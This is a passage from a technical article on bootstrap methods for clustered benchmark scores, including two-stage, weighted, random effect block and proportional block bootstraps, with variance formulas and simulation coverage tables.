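The 0.016 comes from the particular ten questions in the cluster. It is already part of the differences between the observed cluster averages, so resampling whole clusters includes it. Redrawing questions within each cluster adds nearly the same amount again. The second stage contributes

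σ_e² (N − D) / N² = 0.16 × 90 / 10,000 = 0.0014

to the variance of the overall average. The first stage contributes 0.0050, which makes 0.0065 after rounding, although the true variance is 0.0056.

McCullagh derived the variance for several resampling schemes, and the next table applies those formulas to the ten clusters of ten.

| Resampling scheme | Expected variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
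| Redraw single scores, ignoring clusters | 0.0019 | 0.044 |
| Keep every cluster, redraw scores within each | 0.0014 | 0.038 |
| Draw whole clusters | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| Draw clusters, then scores within each drawn cluster | 0.0065 | 0.080 |
| Redraw scores within each cluster, then draw clusters | 0.0078 | 0.088 |
| True value | 0.0056 | 0.075 |

The order of the two stages matters. If the evaluator resamples the scores first, a cluster later drawn twice contributes two identical copies of its resampled scores, so the extra noise in the copies does not average out.

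With ten clusters, the two methods are similarly accurate: the two-stage standard error is 8% too large and the whole-cluster one is 5% too small. Drawing whole clusters becomes the better choice as more clusters of ten questions are added, because the error in the whole-cluster estimate shrinks towards zero while the two-stage variance levels off at about 26% too large. Larger clusters would reduce the two-stage error, because the average of a large cluster contains little noise from individual questions. Weaker correlation within clusters would increase it. If scores within clusters were uncorrelated, the two-stage variance would be almost twice the true value.

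The same double counting occurs with unequal clusters, but the amount depends on cluster size. Cluster i adds (n_i − 1)σ_e²/N² at the second stage. A cluster with one question adds nothing, because every draw returns that question. A cluster of two adds half of its true question-level noise, and a cluster of 40 adds nearly all of it. If every cluster had one question, the two-stage bootstrap would be the same as the ordinary bootstrap, which is correct for independent scores. In the running example, the second stage adds 0.0014, the same as with equal clusters, because N and D are unchanged. This happens to offset part of the shortfall from the first stage, but the second stage doesn't measure what the first one missed, so the two errors would not cancel in general.

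Asparouhov and Muthén compared whole-cluster and two-stage resampling on simulated data with 100 clusters of 20. For the overall mean, the standard errors were almost the same, 0.101 for whole clusters and 0.103 for two stages, because most of the uncertainty came from differences between clusters. For a regression slope and the residual variance, which depend on variation within clusters, the two-stage standard errors were about 30% too large. Counting all of the noise twice would make them 41% too large. Mplus therefore resamples only whole clusters for two-level models.

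The two-stage resamples look realistic, which probably explains the method's appeal. But Field and Welsh found that the distribution of the resampled observations is not a useful guide to whether a bootstrap estimates the variance consistently. One way to fix the two-stage method is to shrink the cluster averages towards the overall average before resampling, so that their variance is about σ_u² alone, and then add question-level noise once.

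### Random weights instead of draws

Drawing a cluster twice has the same effect on the score as doubling its weight, and missing it has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. The K_i can therefore be seen as random weights that happen to be whole numbers. The weighted cluster bootstrap, which statisticians call the generalised cluster bootstrap, replaces them with independent random weights W_i with mean one and variance one:

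ȳ* = Σ W_i t_i / Σ W_i n_i

Every score in a cluster gets that cluster's weight. For statistics other than an average, the evaluator puts the weights into the equations that define the estimate and solves the equations again.

The weights must have variance one because the bootstrap variance is proportional to the variance of the weights. If the weights have variance τ², the derivation above gives a bootstrap variance of τ² Σ r_i²/N², so τ² = 0.5 would make the standard error about 30% too small. Pang and Welsh (2014), in *The generalised bootstrap for clustered data*, confirmed by theory and simulation that consistency requires weights with variance one.

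Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, discuss three distributions that meet this condition: exponential weights, Poisson weights, and "double-or-nothing" weights, which are 0 or 2 with equal probability. Only exponential weights are always positive, so only they keep every cluster in every resample. Poisson weights drop each cluster 37% of the time, and double-or-nothing weights drop it half the time. Keeping every cluster is useful when a statistic cannot be computed without one of them. For example, if only one passage contains questions of a certain type, a model with a term for that type cannot be fitted to a resample without that passage.

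In the example with the AI model that scores 0.40 on the largest cluster, exponential weights also spread out the resampled scores that had piled up at 0.80. But an average with positive weights cannot exceed the highest cluster average, so the interval still cannot extend past 0.80. With few clusters, exponential weights also give slightly too little variation. For clusters of equal size, their variance is D/(D + 1) times that of the ordinary cluster bootstrap, which is 9% smaller when there are ten clusters.

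Owen and Eckles preferred double-or-nothing weights, which gave the most stable variance estimate for a given number of resamples. That stability mattered because they analysed 18 million Facebook comments and computed only 50 reweightings. An evaluator with a few thousand benchmark scores can run more resamples instead.

There is some evidence that weighting works well for very unequal clusters. Field, Pang and Welsh (2010), in *Bootstrapping robust estimates for clustered data*, gave conditions under which the weighted bootstrap and a bootstrap based on the transformation model are both valid in large samples. Both also performed well in a small simulation. Samanta and Welsh (2013), in *Bootstrapping for highly unbalanced clustered data*, found that the weighted bootstrap did better of the two when they compared them on clusters of very different sizes, using data generated from both the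 random-effect and the transformation models.

That comparison did not test weighting against ordinary resampling of whole clusters, so it does not show that weighting is better. It also leaves open how often the intervals contain the true value (their coverage). According to *Adjusted Random Effect Block Bootstraps for Highly Unbalanced Clustered Data* (Tho, Chambers and Welsh, 2025), Samanta and Welsh examined how well the methods approximate the distribution and variance of the estimates, and no earlier study had measured coverage for highly unbalanced clusters.

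### Drawing clusters in proportion to their size

If an evaluator draws clusters with probability n_i/N instead of 1/D and then pools all their questions, cluster size counts twice. A large cluster is drawn more often and also adds more questions each time, so its expected contribution is proportional to n_i², whereas the question-weighted mean weights it by n_i.

If clusters were drawn with probability proportional to size, the cluster of 40 in the running example would make up 67% (1,600/2,376) of the expected weight in the numerator, although it has only 40% of the questions. The average resample would have 238 questions instead of 100. The resampled scores of the AI model that scores 0.40 on this cluster would centre about ten points below its actual score, and the interval would be for the wrong quantity.

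An evaluator who notices this might keep the size-proportional draws but average the drawn clusters' averages instead of pooling their questions. Each cluster then has the correct expected weight of n_i/N, and the resampled scores centre on the observed one. The spread is still wrong. The variance of such a resampled average is

(1/D) Σ (n_i/N)(ȳ_i − ȳ)²

which gives an expected variance of 0.0045 in the running example, and a standard error of 0.067 where the true value is 0.105. Each resample averages ten independent draws with a weight of 10% each. The real benchmark has one draw with a weight of 40%, and its effective number of clusters is only 4.2. Even the correct cluster bootstrap, at about 0.083, comes closer.

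Size-proportional draws are legitimate in a different kind of bootstrap. Tho and colleagues split each score into a cluster effect and a residual and resample them separately. They draw cluster effects with equal probability and use size-proportional draws only to choose the donor cluster for a receiving cluster's residuals. The number of residuals drawn matches the receiving cluster's size, so the donor's size affects only its chance of being chosen.

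## How does the random effect block bootstrap work, and why does it need equal clusters?

A bootstrap that resamples cluster effects and residuals separately can keep every cluster at its original size. In the running example, each resample then has exactly 100 questions and always includes a cluster of 40, which the cluster bootstrap leaves out 35% of the time. Only the scores change between resamples. However, this approach relies on a linear mixed model to separate the cluster effects from the residuals. The random effect block (REB) bootstrap relies on the model less than two older methods do, but it has a flaw that appears only when clusters differ in size.

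### The parametric bootstrap

The oldest of these methods assumes that the mixed model is correct and simulates new scores from it. The evaluator first fits the model to get estimates μ̂, σ̂_u² and σ̂_e², then draws D new cluster effects from a normal distribution with variance σ̂_u² and N new errors from a normal distribution with variance σ̂_e², and adds them to μ̂ to make an artificial set of scores. The evaluator refits the model to these scores, repeats the process many times, and takes percentile intervals of the refitted estimates.

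For the average score, drawing from a normal distribution does little harm. The variance of an average depends only on σ_u² and σ_e², and an average over many clusters is close to normal anyway. The intervals for the variance components themselves are much more fragile. The sampling variance of an estimated variance from n independent errors is approximately

(κ − 1) σ⁴ / n

where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of the distribution are. It is 3 for normal errors and 15 for the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-squared distribution with a long right tail. With chi-squared errors, the estimate of σ_e² therefore varies √(14/2), or 2.6, times as much as the parametric bootstrap assumes. A nominal 95% interval extends only about 0.74 of the correct standard error on each side and should contain the true value about 54% of the time.

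Carpenter, Goldstein and Rasbash reported almost exactly this in the *Multilevel Modelling Newsletter* (1999). They simulated 500 datasets, each with 4,059 exam scores from 65 schools, using normal school effects and chi-squared errors. The parametric bootstrap's intervals for σ_e² had coverage of 0.55, while its intervals for every other parameter had coverage between 0.93 and 0.96.

### Shrinkage and reflation

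The obvious remedy is to resample the effects and residuals in the data, whatever their distribution, instead of drawing normal ones. But the cluster effects that a mixed model predicts vary too little. When the model predicts the effect of a cluster, it takes the cluster's average deviation from μ̂ and multiplies it by

n_i / (n_i + σ_e²/σ_u²)

This shrinkage makes sense for prediction, because the average of a small cluster is mostly noise. In the running example, where σ_e²/σ_u² is 4, a cluster with one question keeps 20% of its deviation and the cluster of 40 keeps 91%. But the shrunken effects are less spread out than the true ones. With ten clusters of ten questions, their variance would be about 0.029 instead of 0.040, so a bootstrap that resampled them would give intervals that are too narrow.

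Carpenter, Goldstein and Rasbash (2003), in *A novel bootstrap procedure for assessing the relationship between class size*, solved this by "reflating" the effects, or scaling them so that their variance equals σ̂_u². With ten clusters of ten, the evaluator would multiply every effect by about 1.18. The evaluator scales the residuals in the same way, to a variance of σ̂_e², then draws D effects from the reflated effects and N errors from a single pool of all the reflated residuals. In the exam-score simulation, this raised the coverage for σ_e² from 0.55 to 0.93.

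The single pool is a weakness if clusters differ in more than their averages. Suppose an AI model's scores are erratic on some passages and steady on others. Pooling spreads the erratic residuals evenly over all the passages, so no passage in a resample is erratic as a whole. According to Loy and Korobova, Carpenter's method needs independent and identically distributed residuals, whereas the REB bootstrap only needs their covariance structure to be similar across clusters.

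### The REB algorithm

Chambers and Chandra (2011), in *A Semiparametric Block Bootstrap for Clustered Data*, made two changes. They replaced the model's shrunken effects with plain cluster averages, and they took all the residuals for a cluster from one other cluster instead of from a common pool. (The name "random effect block bootstrap" comes from the journal version of 2013.) The basic method has seven steps:

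1. Fit the mixed model to get μ̂, σ̂_u² and σ̂_e².
2. Subtract μ̂ from every score to get the marginal residuals, r_ij = y_ij − μ̂. If the model has other fixed terms, such as question type, subtract those too.
3. Average the marginal residuals in each cluster to get its effect, û_i. What remains of each score is its within-cluster residual, ê_ij = r_ij − û_i.
4. For each cluster, draw one of the D effects at random, with replacement.
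5. For each cluster, pick a donor cluster at random, with the same chance for every cluster. Draw n_i residuals with replacement from the donor's residuals.
6. Add μ̂, the drawn effect and the drawn residuals to make new scores.
7. Refit the model to the new scores. Repeat steps 4 to 7 about 1,000 times and take the percentile intervals of the refitted estimates.

For example, suppose μ̂ is 0.70 and a passage has three questions with partial-credit scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. The marginal residuals are −0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, so the passage's effect is 0.10 and its within-cluster residuals are −0.20, 0 and 0.20. In one resample, a passage with five questions might receive the effect of 0.10 and five draws from these three residuals. The draws are with replacement, so a smaller passage can supply residuals to a larger one.

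The donor's residuals are the "block" in the method's name. If a passage's residuals vary widely, so will those of the cluster that receives them. Step 5 draws each residual separately, which doesn't preserve the order of the scores, so even if neighbouring questions in a passage have similar residuals, neighbouring questions in the resample generally won't.

Step 4 assumes that any cluster's effect could equally well have belonged to any other cluster. This is false if cluster size is informative. For example, the AI model from earlier scores 0.40 on the cluster of 40 questions and 0.80 on the rest. The cluster of 40 receives the low effect in only one resample in ten, on average. After centring, the resampled scores spread around the mixed model's intercept of 0.73, even if the evaluator calculates the question-weighted mean from each resample, whereas the observed question-weighted mean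 was 0.64. The cluster bootstrap avoids this problem because it always redraws a cluster's size and scores together.

### Unscaled, prescaled and postscaled versions

The seven steps are the unscaled version, REB-0. It draws cluster effects and errors with the wrong variances even when all clusters have the same size n. The û_i are plain cluster averages, so their variance is about σ_u² + σ_e²/n instead of σ_u². The residuals exclude their cluster's average error, so their variance is only σ_e²(1 − 1/n). With clusters of five and the running example's variances, the cluster effects have a variance of 0.072 instead of 0.040, and the errors have a variance of 0.128 instead of 0.160.

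The prescaled version, REB-1, corrects this before resampling. The evaluator multiplies the effects by a constant so that their average square is σ̂_u², then centres them at zero. The evaluator also multiplies the residuals by a second constant so that their average square is σ̂_e². Chambers and Chandra took the idea from Carpenter's reflation, which enlarges shrunken averages because they vary too little. REB-1 usually makes the effects smaller, because they are plain averages and vary too much.

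The postscaled version, REB-2, uses the same resampling but corrects the refitted estimates afterwards. A step called tilting transforms the logarithms of the bootstrap estimates of σ_u² and σ_e² so that they are uncorrelated, as they should be in large samples. A second step, tethering, then shifts the bootstrap estimates of μ and each other fixed term so that their average equals the original estimate for that term. Tethering multiplies the variance estimates by a factor instead of shifting them, which keeps them positive.

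Chambers and Chandra tried a further adjustment that matched the spread of the variance estimates to the spread that the model's theory predicts. They dropped it because it made the intervals too sensitive to the model's assumptions, which they had set out to avoid.

The argument for REB-1 is that the refitted estimates should centre on the original ones. The equations that define the estimates involve only the averages and variances of the effects and errors. If the drawn effects and errors average zero and have variances σ̂_u² and σ̂_e², the equations hold on average at the original estimates, even if the distributions aren't normal.

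### The original simulations

Chambers and Chandra tested all three versions on artificial data with 100 clusters and either five or 20 scores in every cluster. Each score was 1 + 2x plus a cluster effect and an error, where x was a random number between 0 and 1. In the scenarios with independent errors, the cluster effects had a variance of 0.04 and the errors had a variance of 0.16, as in the running example. They generated 1,000 datasets per scenario and 1,000 resamples per dataset. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, first for σ_u² and then for σ_e². In the chi-squared columns, both the cluster effects and the errors are chi-squared. In the autocorrelated columns, each error in a cluster is half the previous one plus new normal noise.

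| Method | Normal, size 5 | Normal, size 20 | Chi-squared, size 5 | Chi-squared, size 20 | Autocorrelated, size 5 | Autocorrelated, size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.61, 0.54 | 0.95, 0.77 | 0.95, 0.82 |
| Carpenter | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.95, 0.76 | 0.94, 0.83 |
| REB-0 | 0.23, 0.26 | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.28, 0.08 | 0.90, 0.64 |
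| REB-1 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.99 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.82, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| REB-2 | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.94, 0.99 | 0.82, 0.97 | 0.83, 0.99 | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.97 |

REB-1 did best overall. Its one clear failure was a coverage of 0.82 for σ_u² with chi-squared data and clusters of 20. REB-0 failed with clusters of five, where its variances are least accurate, and partly recovered with clusters of 20. The parametric bootstrap failed on chi-squared data about as badly as the kurtosis formula predicts. A fourth scenario, with a single autocorrelated series across all the clusters, gave similar results to the third. Repeating the first three scenarios with 50 clusters also gave similar results.

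REB-1's intervals for σ_e² are too wide, with coverage of 0.99. Picking a donor and then drawing from its residuals counts some noise twice, as the two-stage bootstrap does. For large clusters with normal errors, this makes the standard error of σ̂_e² about √2 times too large, and intervals widened by that factor would contain the true value 99.4% of the time. The extra width probably also explains some of REB-1's success with autocorrelated errors, since the method does not reproduce the autocorrelation.

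An evaluator who only wants an error bar for a score gains little from the REB bootstrap. For the model's intercept, every method except Carpenter's had coverage between 0.94 and 0.97 when errors were independent, and between 0.90 and 0.95 when they were autocorrelated. Coverage for Carpenter's method fell as low as 0.75, but Chambers and Chandra suspected a bias in their implementation of it, so the comparison may be unfair. The REB bootstrap is more useful for intervals for the variance components, or for quantities calculated from them, such as the intraclass correlation.

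### The failure with unequal clusters

All of these results are for clusters of equal size. Chambers and Chandra's 2011 conference slides, *A Semi-Parametric Block Bootstrap Approach for Clustered Data*, also list only equal sizes in their simulation design. According to Tho and colleagues, the method implicitly assumes equal sizes, and the effects and errors it draws have the wrong variances when cluster sizes differ.

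The problem starts with small clusters. If a cluster has one question, that question's score is the cluster average, so its within-cluster residual is always exactly zero. In a cluster with two questions, the average lies halfway between the scores and absorbs half of the error variance. In general, the expected squared residual in a cluster of size n_i is

E(ê_ij²) = σ_e² (1 − 1/n_i)

When all clusters are the same size, every residual is too small by the same factor, and REB-1's single constant corrects them all. When sizes differ, the constant is a compromise, and its value depends on how the evaluator averages the squared residuals. REB-1 averages them over questions, so a large cluster counts for more. But it picks donors with equal chance, so a cluster with one question is as likely to supply residuals as the cluster of 40. If m_i is the average squared residual in cluster i, the variance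 of a drawn error is

σ̂_e² × [ (1/D) Σ m_i ] / [ Σ (n_i/N) m_i ]

The numerator is the cluster-weighted mean of the m_i and the denominator is their question-weighted mean. The expected values for the running example are as follows.

| Cluster size | Expected m_i, as a share of σ_e² | Share of donor draws | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two clusters) | 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 (two clusters) | 0.50 | 20% | 4% |
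| 4 | 0.75 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.93 | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.98 | 10% | 40% |
| Average m_i with these weights | | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The scaling would be correct if the raw residuals had 90% of the error variance, but the residuals REB-1 draws have only 63%. The errors in the resamples therefore have about 63/90, or 70%, of the variance they should have. If σ̂_e² is 0.16, the refitted estimates centre on about 0.11. Each cluster also has a one-in-five chance of getting a donor with a single question. When the cluster of 40 gets such a donor, all 40 of its new scores are identical.

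The ratio can be written in terms of two averages of the cluster sizes:

(1 − 1/H) / (1 − 1/n̄)

where n̄ is the ordinary average and H is the harmonic mean, D divided by the sum of the 1/n_i. In the example n̄ is 10 and H is 2.7. The harmonic mean is always below the ordinary average unless all sizes are equal, so if the error variance is the same in every cluster, REB-1 can only make the errors too small on average. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest clusters. If half the clusters have five questions and half have 50, the variance is 8% too small. If half have one question and half have 50, it is 49% too small.

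Adding clusters with the same mix of sizes lowers coverage, because the interval for σ_e² narrows around the wrong value. This probably explains most of the drop that Tho and colleagues found in simulations, where REB-1's coverage for σ_e² fell from 0.996 with equal clusters to 0.252 with very unequal ones.

REB-1 also has a smaller error in its cluster effects, because it scales them before centring them. The order makes no difference when clusters are equal, since the effects already average zero, but with unequal clusters the mixed model gives more weight to large clusters, so the effects generally don't average zero. For the AI model that does badly on the largest cluster, they average 0.03, and scaling first makes their variance about 5% too small.

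These errors have little effect on the interval for the score itself, because most of the score's uncertainty comes from differences between clusters. If the fitted variances were exactly right, REB-1 would give the question-weighted mean in the running example a standard error of 0.102 instead of the true 0.105. Comparisons within clusters are affected much more. If an evaluator tests two prompt formats on questions from the same passages, the passage effects cancel and only the question-level errors remain. The standard error of the difference is then about 16% too small, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true difference about 90% of the time. The intraclass correlation would centre on about 0.26 in the resamples instead of 0.20.

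### The 2011 remark about sizes from 1 to 100

Chambers and Chandra repeated the scenario with normal errors using unequal clusters, whose sizes ranged from 1 to 100, about half of them 10 or less. They reported that REB-1 and REB-2 "performed satisfactorily", but did not give coverage figures or list the cluster sizes.

The remark is easy to reconcile with the algebra for REB-2, because tethering scales the bootstrap estimates of σ_e² so that their average equals the original estimate, which removes the bias whatever its cause. REB-1 has no such correction. Its unnecessarily wide intervals could hide a bias, but only a very small one. With 50 clusters of five and 50 of 50, for instance, the 8% shortfall is almost three times the standard error of σ̂_e² for normal data. Without the figures, the remark is weak evidence against a failure that follows directly from how the method draws its residuals.

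Chambers and Chandra also applied the method to 3,177 rain-gauge readings from a trial of devices meant to increase rainfall. They grouped the readings in two ways, with cluster sizes from 1 to 57 in one and from 1 to 197 in the other. The REB standard errors for the variance components were often more than twice those of the parametric and Carpenter bootstraps. Chambers and Chandra considered the wider intervals more realistic because the model's assumptions were doubtful for rainfall. They may be right, but the true variances are unknown, and the block draws would widen these intervals even if every assumption held. With many small clusters, donors whose residuals are all zero or nearly zero widen them further.

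Loy and Korobova's R package offers all three versions and centres the cluster effects before scaling them, which avoids the smaller flaw. But like the original method, it gives every donor the same chance of being drawn, so an evaluator who runs REB-1 on a benchmark with many one-question clusters will still get errors that are too small.

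## What do the versions for unequal clusters change, and how often do their intervals cover?

REB-1 goes wrong with unequal clusters because it scales the residuals with one set of weights and picks donors with another. Changing either the donor draw or the scaling can make the weights match. Tho, Chambers and Welsh (2025) change the draw in *A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* and call the result the proportional REB bootstrap, or PREB. The paper's first version, which appeared in October 2025 as *Adjusted Random Effect Block Bootstraps for Highly Unbalanced Clustered Data*, also includes a modified REB bootstrap, MREB, which changes the scaling. The first version covers only random-intercept models, while the later one leaves out MREB and adds random slopes and autocorrelated errors.

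### Matching the donors to the scaling

Suppose the evaluator multiplies every residual by a constant c and picks cluster i as the donor with probability p_i. If m_i is again the average squared residual in cluster i, a drawn error has variance c² Σ p_i m_i. Each repair makes this equal to σ̂_e²:

PREB: p_i = n_i/N and c² = σ̂_e² / Σ (n_i/N) m_i, so c² Σ p_i m_i = σ̂_e²

MREB: p_i = 1/D and c² = σ̂_e² / Σ (1/D) m_i, so c² Σ p_i m_i = σ̂_e²

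REB-1 uses c from the first line and p_i from the second. Both versions for unequal clusters also centre the cluster effects before scaling them, so the drawn effects average zero and have variance exactly σ̂_u². The three methods are identical when all clusters are the same size.

The next table shows them applied to the running example, using the expected value of each m_i. The suffix 1 marks the prescaled version of each method, as it did for REB.

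| | REB-1 | PREB-1 | MREB-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to every residual | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Share of donor draws that pick a one-question cluster | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Share of donor draws that pick the cluster of 40 | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Variance of an error drawn from the cluster of 40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Variance of a drawn error, averaged over donors | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

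MREB gets the average variability of the errors right only because errors from the large donors, which are about 50% too variable, make up for the fifth of clusters that still receive all-zero errors. PREB mostly avoids this problem, but 40% of its donor draws pick the largest cluster. If an AI model's scores are erratic on that cluster's passage, PREB spreads the erratic residuals over nearly half of the clusters. PREB looks like the better repair when the error variance is about the same in every cluster.

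Either version gives the question-weighted mean the right standard error if the fitted variances are right and cluster effects are unrelated to size. The residuals average zero within each donor, so errors from the same donor are uncorrelated, and the variance of the resampled mean is σ̂_u² Σ n_i²/N² + σ̂_e²/N. In the running example, this gives the true standard error of 0.105, whereas the cluster bootstrap gives about 0.083 on average. But ten clusters are too few to estimate σ_u² well, so the fitted variances may well be wrong.

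### What Fisher consistency guarantees

Tho and colleagues prove that PREB is Fisher consistent, which is different from having correct coverage. An estimate is Fisher consistent if the equations that define it hold on average at the true value. For a mixed model, these equations compare the scores with their expected values, and the squares and products of deviations from those values with the variances and covariances in the model. They hold on average whenever the model has the right means, variances and covariances, even if the scores aren't normally distributed.

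In a resample, the fitted values take the place of the true ones. PREB and MREB draw effects and errors with exactly the fitted variances, so in large samples their refitted estimates centre on the original estimates even when cluster sizes differ.

Fisher consistency does not guarantee that an interval has the right width. The parametric bootstrap satisfies the same conditions, yet its intervals for σ_e² are far too narrow when errors are chi-squared, because the conditions cover only means, variances and covariances, not heavy tails. Tho and colleagues cite earlier theory to conclude that PREB's percentile intervals are consistent for every parameter. The algebra supports this conclusion for the mean, because the spread of the estimated mean depends only on variances and covariances. But the intervals for σ_e² are too wide, and they widen as cluster sizes become more unequal.

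A rough calculation for normal errors and fairly large clusters shows by how much:

1. The average squared residual of donor i has a sampling variance of about 2σ_e⁴/n_i. Averaged over donors drawn in proportion to size, this is 2σ_e⁴D/N.
2. All n_k errors in receiving cluster k share one donor, so the donor's luck enters the cluster's sum of squares n_k times, and its variance n_k² times. Over all clusters this contributes 2σ_e⁴(D/N) Σ n_k², which equals 2σ_e⁴N(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation of the cluster sizes.
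3. The separate draws within donors contribute another 2σ_e⁴N, which alone would have been about the right amount.

The total is (2 + CV²) times the correct variance. With equal clusters the factor is 2, which is the double counting described earlier for REB-1. With a CV of 1 the factor is 3, so the standard error of σ̂_e² is about 1.7 times too large, and the interval is as wide as a correct interval from a third of the data. MREB's intervals should be even wider, because MREB picks small clusters more often and their average squared residuals are the noisiest.

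### Coverage with clusters of 1 to 42

The first version of the paper reports a test of the methods on 500 simulated datasets, each with 100 clusters of 1 to 42 scores. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals. The cluster bootstrap here refits the mixed model to every resample, so all three methods estimate the same intercept.

| Method | Intercept, normal errors | Intercept, chi-squared errors | σ_e², normal errors |
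|---|---|---|---|
| PREB-1 | 0.950 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| REB-1 | 0.916 | 0.886 | 0.252 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.924 |

With 500 datasets, a method whose true coverage is 0.95 will usually have an estimated coverage between 0.93 and 0.97. PREB-1 and the cluster bootstrap are therefore indistinguishable for the intercept, and both cover slightly less than 95% of the time with chi-squared errors. An evaluator who only wants an error bar on a score from 100 clusters gains nothing from PREB, because resampling whole passages works as well and doesn't require splitting scores into effects and residuals.

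REB-1's shortfall for the intercept is larger than its small effect on the error bar of an average would suggest, probably because of the design of the simulations. REB-1 makes individual errors too small, and in this design they contribute more to the uncertainty of the intercept than to that of an average. As in Chambers and Chandra's simulations, each score depends on a variable x between 0 and 1, so the intercept is the expected score at x = 0, at the edge of the data. Its uncertainty includes that of the slope, which comes almost entirely from individual errors. With 100 clusters of ten and the running example's variances, individual errors would supply about 60% of the variance of such an intercept but less than 30% of the variance of a plain average.

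For σ_e², PREB-1's coverage of 1.000 is a great improvement on 0.252, but it is further from 0.95 than the cluster bootstrap's 0.924. The later version gives a CV of 1.007 for a set of cluster sizes with the same range, 1 to 42. With that CV, by the calculation above, PREB's interval would miss the true value about once in 1,500 datasets, which is consistent with a simulation that had no misses in 500.

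The stronger evidence for PREB comes from non-normal data. In the later version's simulations of a random-intercept model with chi-squared effects and errors, most of the other methods had low coverage for both variance components, while PREB's coverage stayed close to 95%. Heavy-tailed data usually contain too few extreme values for resampling to reproduce the full spread, and the extra width of PREB's intervals probably offsets this. Coverage for the variance components matters to an evaluator who wants an interval for the intraclass correlation, for instance to decide whether the next benchmark should have more passages or more questions per passage.

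The first version also applied the methods to a trial of rainfall-enhancing devices in Oman, whose clusters differ greatly in size. The resampled values of σ_e² centred on the original estimate with PREB-1 and MREB-1 but not with REB-1. REB-1 also gave the narrowest distributions for all the fixed terms. The practical conclusion was nearly the same with all three methods. For the average effect of the devices, four of the 500 resampled estimates were at or below zero with PREB-1 (0.008), one with MREB-1 (0.002) and none with REB-1.

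### Random slopes

The later version lets clusters differ in more than their average. Suppose an evaluator adds a worked example to the prompt for half of the questions in each passage. The example may help more on some passages than on others, and a second cluster effect, called a random slope, captures this variation. PREB uses a matrix to scale the two effects so that they have the fitted variances and covariance, then draws each passage's two effects together.

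This method needs more data from every cluster. Tho and colleagues calculate both effects from the cluster's own scores, so each cluster must have at least two scores and include both prompt formats. Two of the ten clusters in the running example have only one question, so the evaluator could not use the method without dropping them, which would change the benchmark. The simulations with random slopes used clusters of at least four because the fits tended to be unstable with smaller ones. The researchers also replaced a few datasets in which the fitted covariance matrix was singular, so the reported coverage is for datasets that the model could fit without trouble.

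Tho and colleagues simulated the models with and without a random slope, combining each with four ways of generating the scores and three sets of cluster sizes. They report that PREB's coverage was close to 95% for all parameters, although by the calculation above its intervals for σ_e² should still be too wide when errors are normal and independent. The paper gives the number of datasets per setting as 100 in one place and 500 in another. If it was 100, an observed coverage anywhere from 91% to 99% would be compatible with a true coverage of 95%.

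REB-1's coverage for σ_e² was clearly too low when cluster sizes ran from 4 to 45, and improved noticeably when every cluster had one more score. The harmonic mean formula predicts this, because one extra score affects the smallest clusters most. The cluster bootstrap performed reasonably well in the random-slope simulations with independent errors, for every set of cluster sizes and for both normal and chi-squared data. The comparison did not include the weighted cluster bootstrap, which Samanta and Welsh had preferred to the transformation bootstrap for very unequal clusters.

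### Autocorrelated errors

The other addition is for scores that come in a meaningful order, such as a patient's successive blood tests. It models each error as ρ times the previous one plus new noise. With ρ = 0.5, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, errors two places apart 0.25, and errors five places apart 0.03. PREB estimates ρ, subtracts ρ̂ times the previous residual from each residual, resamples the remainders, and rebuilds the series.

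PREB's largest advantage in the simulations was with autocorrelated errors, but the comparison overstates that advantage because PREB refitted a model that allows for autocorrelation, while most of its rivals refitted one that assumes independent errors. With equal clusters of ten, σ_u² = 0.04, σ_e² = 0.16 and ρ = 0.5, two errors from the same cluster have an average correlation of about 0.18. A model with independent errors treats this correlation as part of the cluster effect, so its estimates centre on about 0.068 for σ_u² and 0.132 for σ_e², and no way of resampling can correct that. When Tho and colleagues refitted the model with autocorrelation to ordinary cluster bootstrap resamples, coverage was good again.

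The error bar on an average score is much less sensitive to this mistake. In the same example, the variance of a cluster average is 0.082 under both models, because the simpler model's lower σ_e² is offset by its higher σ_u².

Benchmark questions rarely need the autocorrelated model. If the questions about a passage are in arbitrary order, there is no reason for the third to resemble the fourth more than the ninth. Shuffling them would change ρ̂ without changing anything about the AI model or the passage. The term u_i already accounts for any correlation that all the pairs share. In small clusters, this shared correlation is also hard to separate from autocorrelation. In a cluster of two, for example, the covariance between the scores is σ_u² + ρσ_e², and only the sum can be estimated from the data. An evaluator who suspects autocorrelation can shuffle the questions within each cluster several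 times and refit the model each time. If ρ̂ is not clearly larger for the original order than for the shuffled ones, the simpler model is enough.

The order does matter in a few kinds of evaluation. In a long conversation, an early misunderstanding can affect the next few answers and then fade. An agent working through a series of tasks in one software environment may carry a mistake from one task to the next.

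### Keeping each cluster's own residuals

Letting each cluster redraw its own residuals, instead of taking them from a donor cluster, also avoids REB-1's mismatch. Tho and colleagues tested this variant and credited it to *Bootstrap-based statistical inference for linear mixed effects under misspecifications* (Reluga, Lombardía and Sperlich, 2024). An earlier preprint of that work, *Simple bootstrap for linear mixed effects under model misspecification* (Reluga and Sperlich, 2022), describes a method that instead draws residuals from one pool, as Carpenter's does.

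The variant without donors suits an average score rather well. Cluster i contributes n_i errors with variance c²m_i, so with REB-1's scaling the error variance, averaged over questions, is exactly σ̂_e². The question-weighted mean therefore gets the right error variance even when cluster sizes differ. A passage whose scores vary widely also keeps that variability in every resample, and there is no random choice of donor to add further variation.

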